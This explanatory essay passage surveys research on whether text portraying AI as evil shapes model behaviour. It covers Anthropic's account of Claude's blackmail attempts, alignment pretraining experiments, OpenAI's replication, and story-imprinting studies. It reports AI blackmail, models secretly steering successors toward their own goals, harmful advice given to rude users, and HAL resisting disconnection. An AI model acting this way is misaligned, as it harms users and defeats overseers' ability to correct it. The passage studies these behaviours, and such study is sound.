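Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. "Internet text" covers much more than fiction, and the public version of *Teaching Claude why* does not name science fiction as the cause.

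Most headlines narrowed the claim to stories. The Next Web reported that Claude had learned to blackmail by reading them. Leistner (2026) attributed the same explanation to Anthropic in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) named the genre in its headline and quoted the technical account's sentence about science fiction, including the words "most likely".

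The headlines had a basis in what Anthropic had published, but they left out the company's doubt and its admission about safety training. The Next Web's headline alone would suggest that researchers had traced the blackmail to particular reading material. The article lists Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL, though neither of Anthropic's accounts mentions them. Further down, it describes the explanation as plausible but probably incomplete.

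Kitzinger's warning that experts use science fiction as an alibi applies only partly here. A company whose product blackmails people has a reason to blame fiction, but Anthropic also blamed its own training.

### Models trained on different text about AI

A more direct way to test whether text about AI affects models' behaviour is to train several models on data that differs only in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

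The researchers trained the first model on ordinary text. For the second, they filtered out documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL, which together made up about 9 per cent of the main pretraining text. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of extra documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the extra documents for one model and well in those for the other.

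Language models wrote these extra documents, nearly 15 million in all. Some were science fiction passages or film plot summaries, and others imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters. The researchers added no real novels or screenplays, and they did not test the fictional documents separately.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, based on a passage about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the model's own goals. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the misaligned action. The extra documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

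| Text about AI in pretraining | Misalignment, questions with matching documents | Misalignment, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Favourable text had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Extra hostile text raised the score by only 6 percentage points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so a rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that the model had acquired hostile inclinations. The ordinary text may also have contained so much about dangerous AI that another 1 per cent made little difference, just as one more film may have little effect on an audience that has already seen several.

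The filtered model is better evidence that existing writing about AI does harm, because it scored 14 points lower on one set of questions and 18 points lower on the other. But the filter removed fiction, journalism and safety research together, so warnings by Bostrom and Yudkowsky could do as much harm as *The Terminator*. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train a model on text that lacked only the fiction and writing about it. Maynard's finding that about a third of AI films are dystopian cannot settle this, because models are trained on text about films, and probably far more has been written about HAL than about most friendly robots.

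Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training and a prompt asking them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on ordinary text then scored 34 per cent and the one with extra favourable text 9 per cent, so the gap shrank from 36 points to 25. The model with extra hostile text ended up less misaligned than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train out. But when they added the hostile text only towards the end of pretraining, the model remained more misaligned after post-training.

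A model that picks an answer from two options may act differently when it has real tools. The researchers could also train each version only once. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a reader suspected that much of the effect arose because the questions closely resembled the training documents, and was surprised that more general favourable text about AI had not worked better. The textbook results address part of this criticism, but both sets of questions came from writing about AI safety and used the same format, so the second set was not very different from the first.

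### Attempts to repeat the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment with a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. Using some of the documents that Tice and colleagues had made, the researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 favourable documents, another on 230,000 hostile ones and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

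On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the three copies came out in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In seven other chat-based tests, the copies trained on favourable and hostile documents mostly had similar results, although the favourable copy behaved better in a version of the blackmail test. Both copies did at least as well as the copy trained on neither kind of document in all seven tests, with a substantial difference in two, including the blackmail test. When the models had to carry out tasks, the three copies scored about the same on average.

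Simple imitation cannot explain this, because it would have made a model trained on thousands of accounts of misbehaving AIs behave worse than one that was not. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind make the possible failures more prominent, and so easier for later training to correct. They also acknowledge that the documents may have taught the models to recognise tests, in which case the improvement would not carry over to real use.

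Anthropic, by contrast, found that the benefits of its documents lasted through further training. Those documents explained the principles its own model was supposed to follow, and the later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's researchers used another team's documents, and their later training focused on ability. The difference in either the documents or the later training could explain the conflicting results.

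Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined how easily later training can override the effects of such reading. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by the rules of a charter or for the highest profit. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

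The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of those examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour profit over the charter. The model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The experiment used a single invented setting without any hostile machines, and most of the results come from one training run each. If stories work in the same way, a villain's example should matter most where later training gives no guidance. That fits the gap Kutasov and colleagues found in Claude's safety training.

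Some critics doubt that favourable stories are safe. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* speculates that a sufficiently perceptive model will notice that its makers fabricated the stories, because nothing else in its training data refers to them, and may come to mistrust its makers. A reply on LessWrong proposes telling the model that the stories are synthetic. It also cites a 2025 study in which the reliability of a document's source made little difference to what models learned from it. More perceptive models might respond differently.

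### Learning from human characters

A model may learn hostile behaviour from stories that are only about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments with short synthetic stories in which all the characters are human. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories about someone giving helpful advice. In 100 of them, the other character insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

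After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. The topics were new to the model. In one example, it gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but after the user insulted it, it recommended bypassing the breaker. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of the rude conversations.

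Pal, the phone assistant in *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, reacts to rudeness in much the same way. A person who bypasses the breaker may start a fire whether or not GPT-4.1 felt insulted.

Another experiment makes it unlikely that the models merely repeat phrases. In its stories, helpers showed whether they liked spreadsheet work only through body language, and they gave good advice either way. When the model Kimi-K2.6 later had to choose between spreadsheet work and comforting somebody, it chose the spreadsheets 66 per cent of the time if it had read about helpers who liked them, 16 per cent if it had read about helpers who disliked them, and 43 per cent if the narration had been neutral.

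The models also learned more from characters who resembled the assistant. The researchers gave helpful characters one odd habit, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and gave dismissive characters a different one. The assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 per cent of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10 per cent. When a prompt told the model to be dismissive, it picked up the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters'.

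All this training took place shortly before the tests, on stories written to convey a single trait. A film plot in a model's pretraining data is one document among a vast number, and much safety training follows pretraining. The experiments show that a model can take on a character's traits, but they don't show that Claude learned blackmail this way.

The researchers did not test whether the same pattern holds for fictional machines. If it does, the most frightening villains may not have the most influence. A helpful model might learn more from HAL than from AM, because HAL is courteous, capable and devoted to its task until the crew plan to disconnect it, while AM hates everybody and has little in common with a polite assistant.
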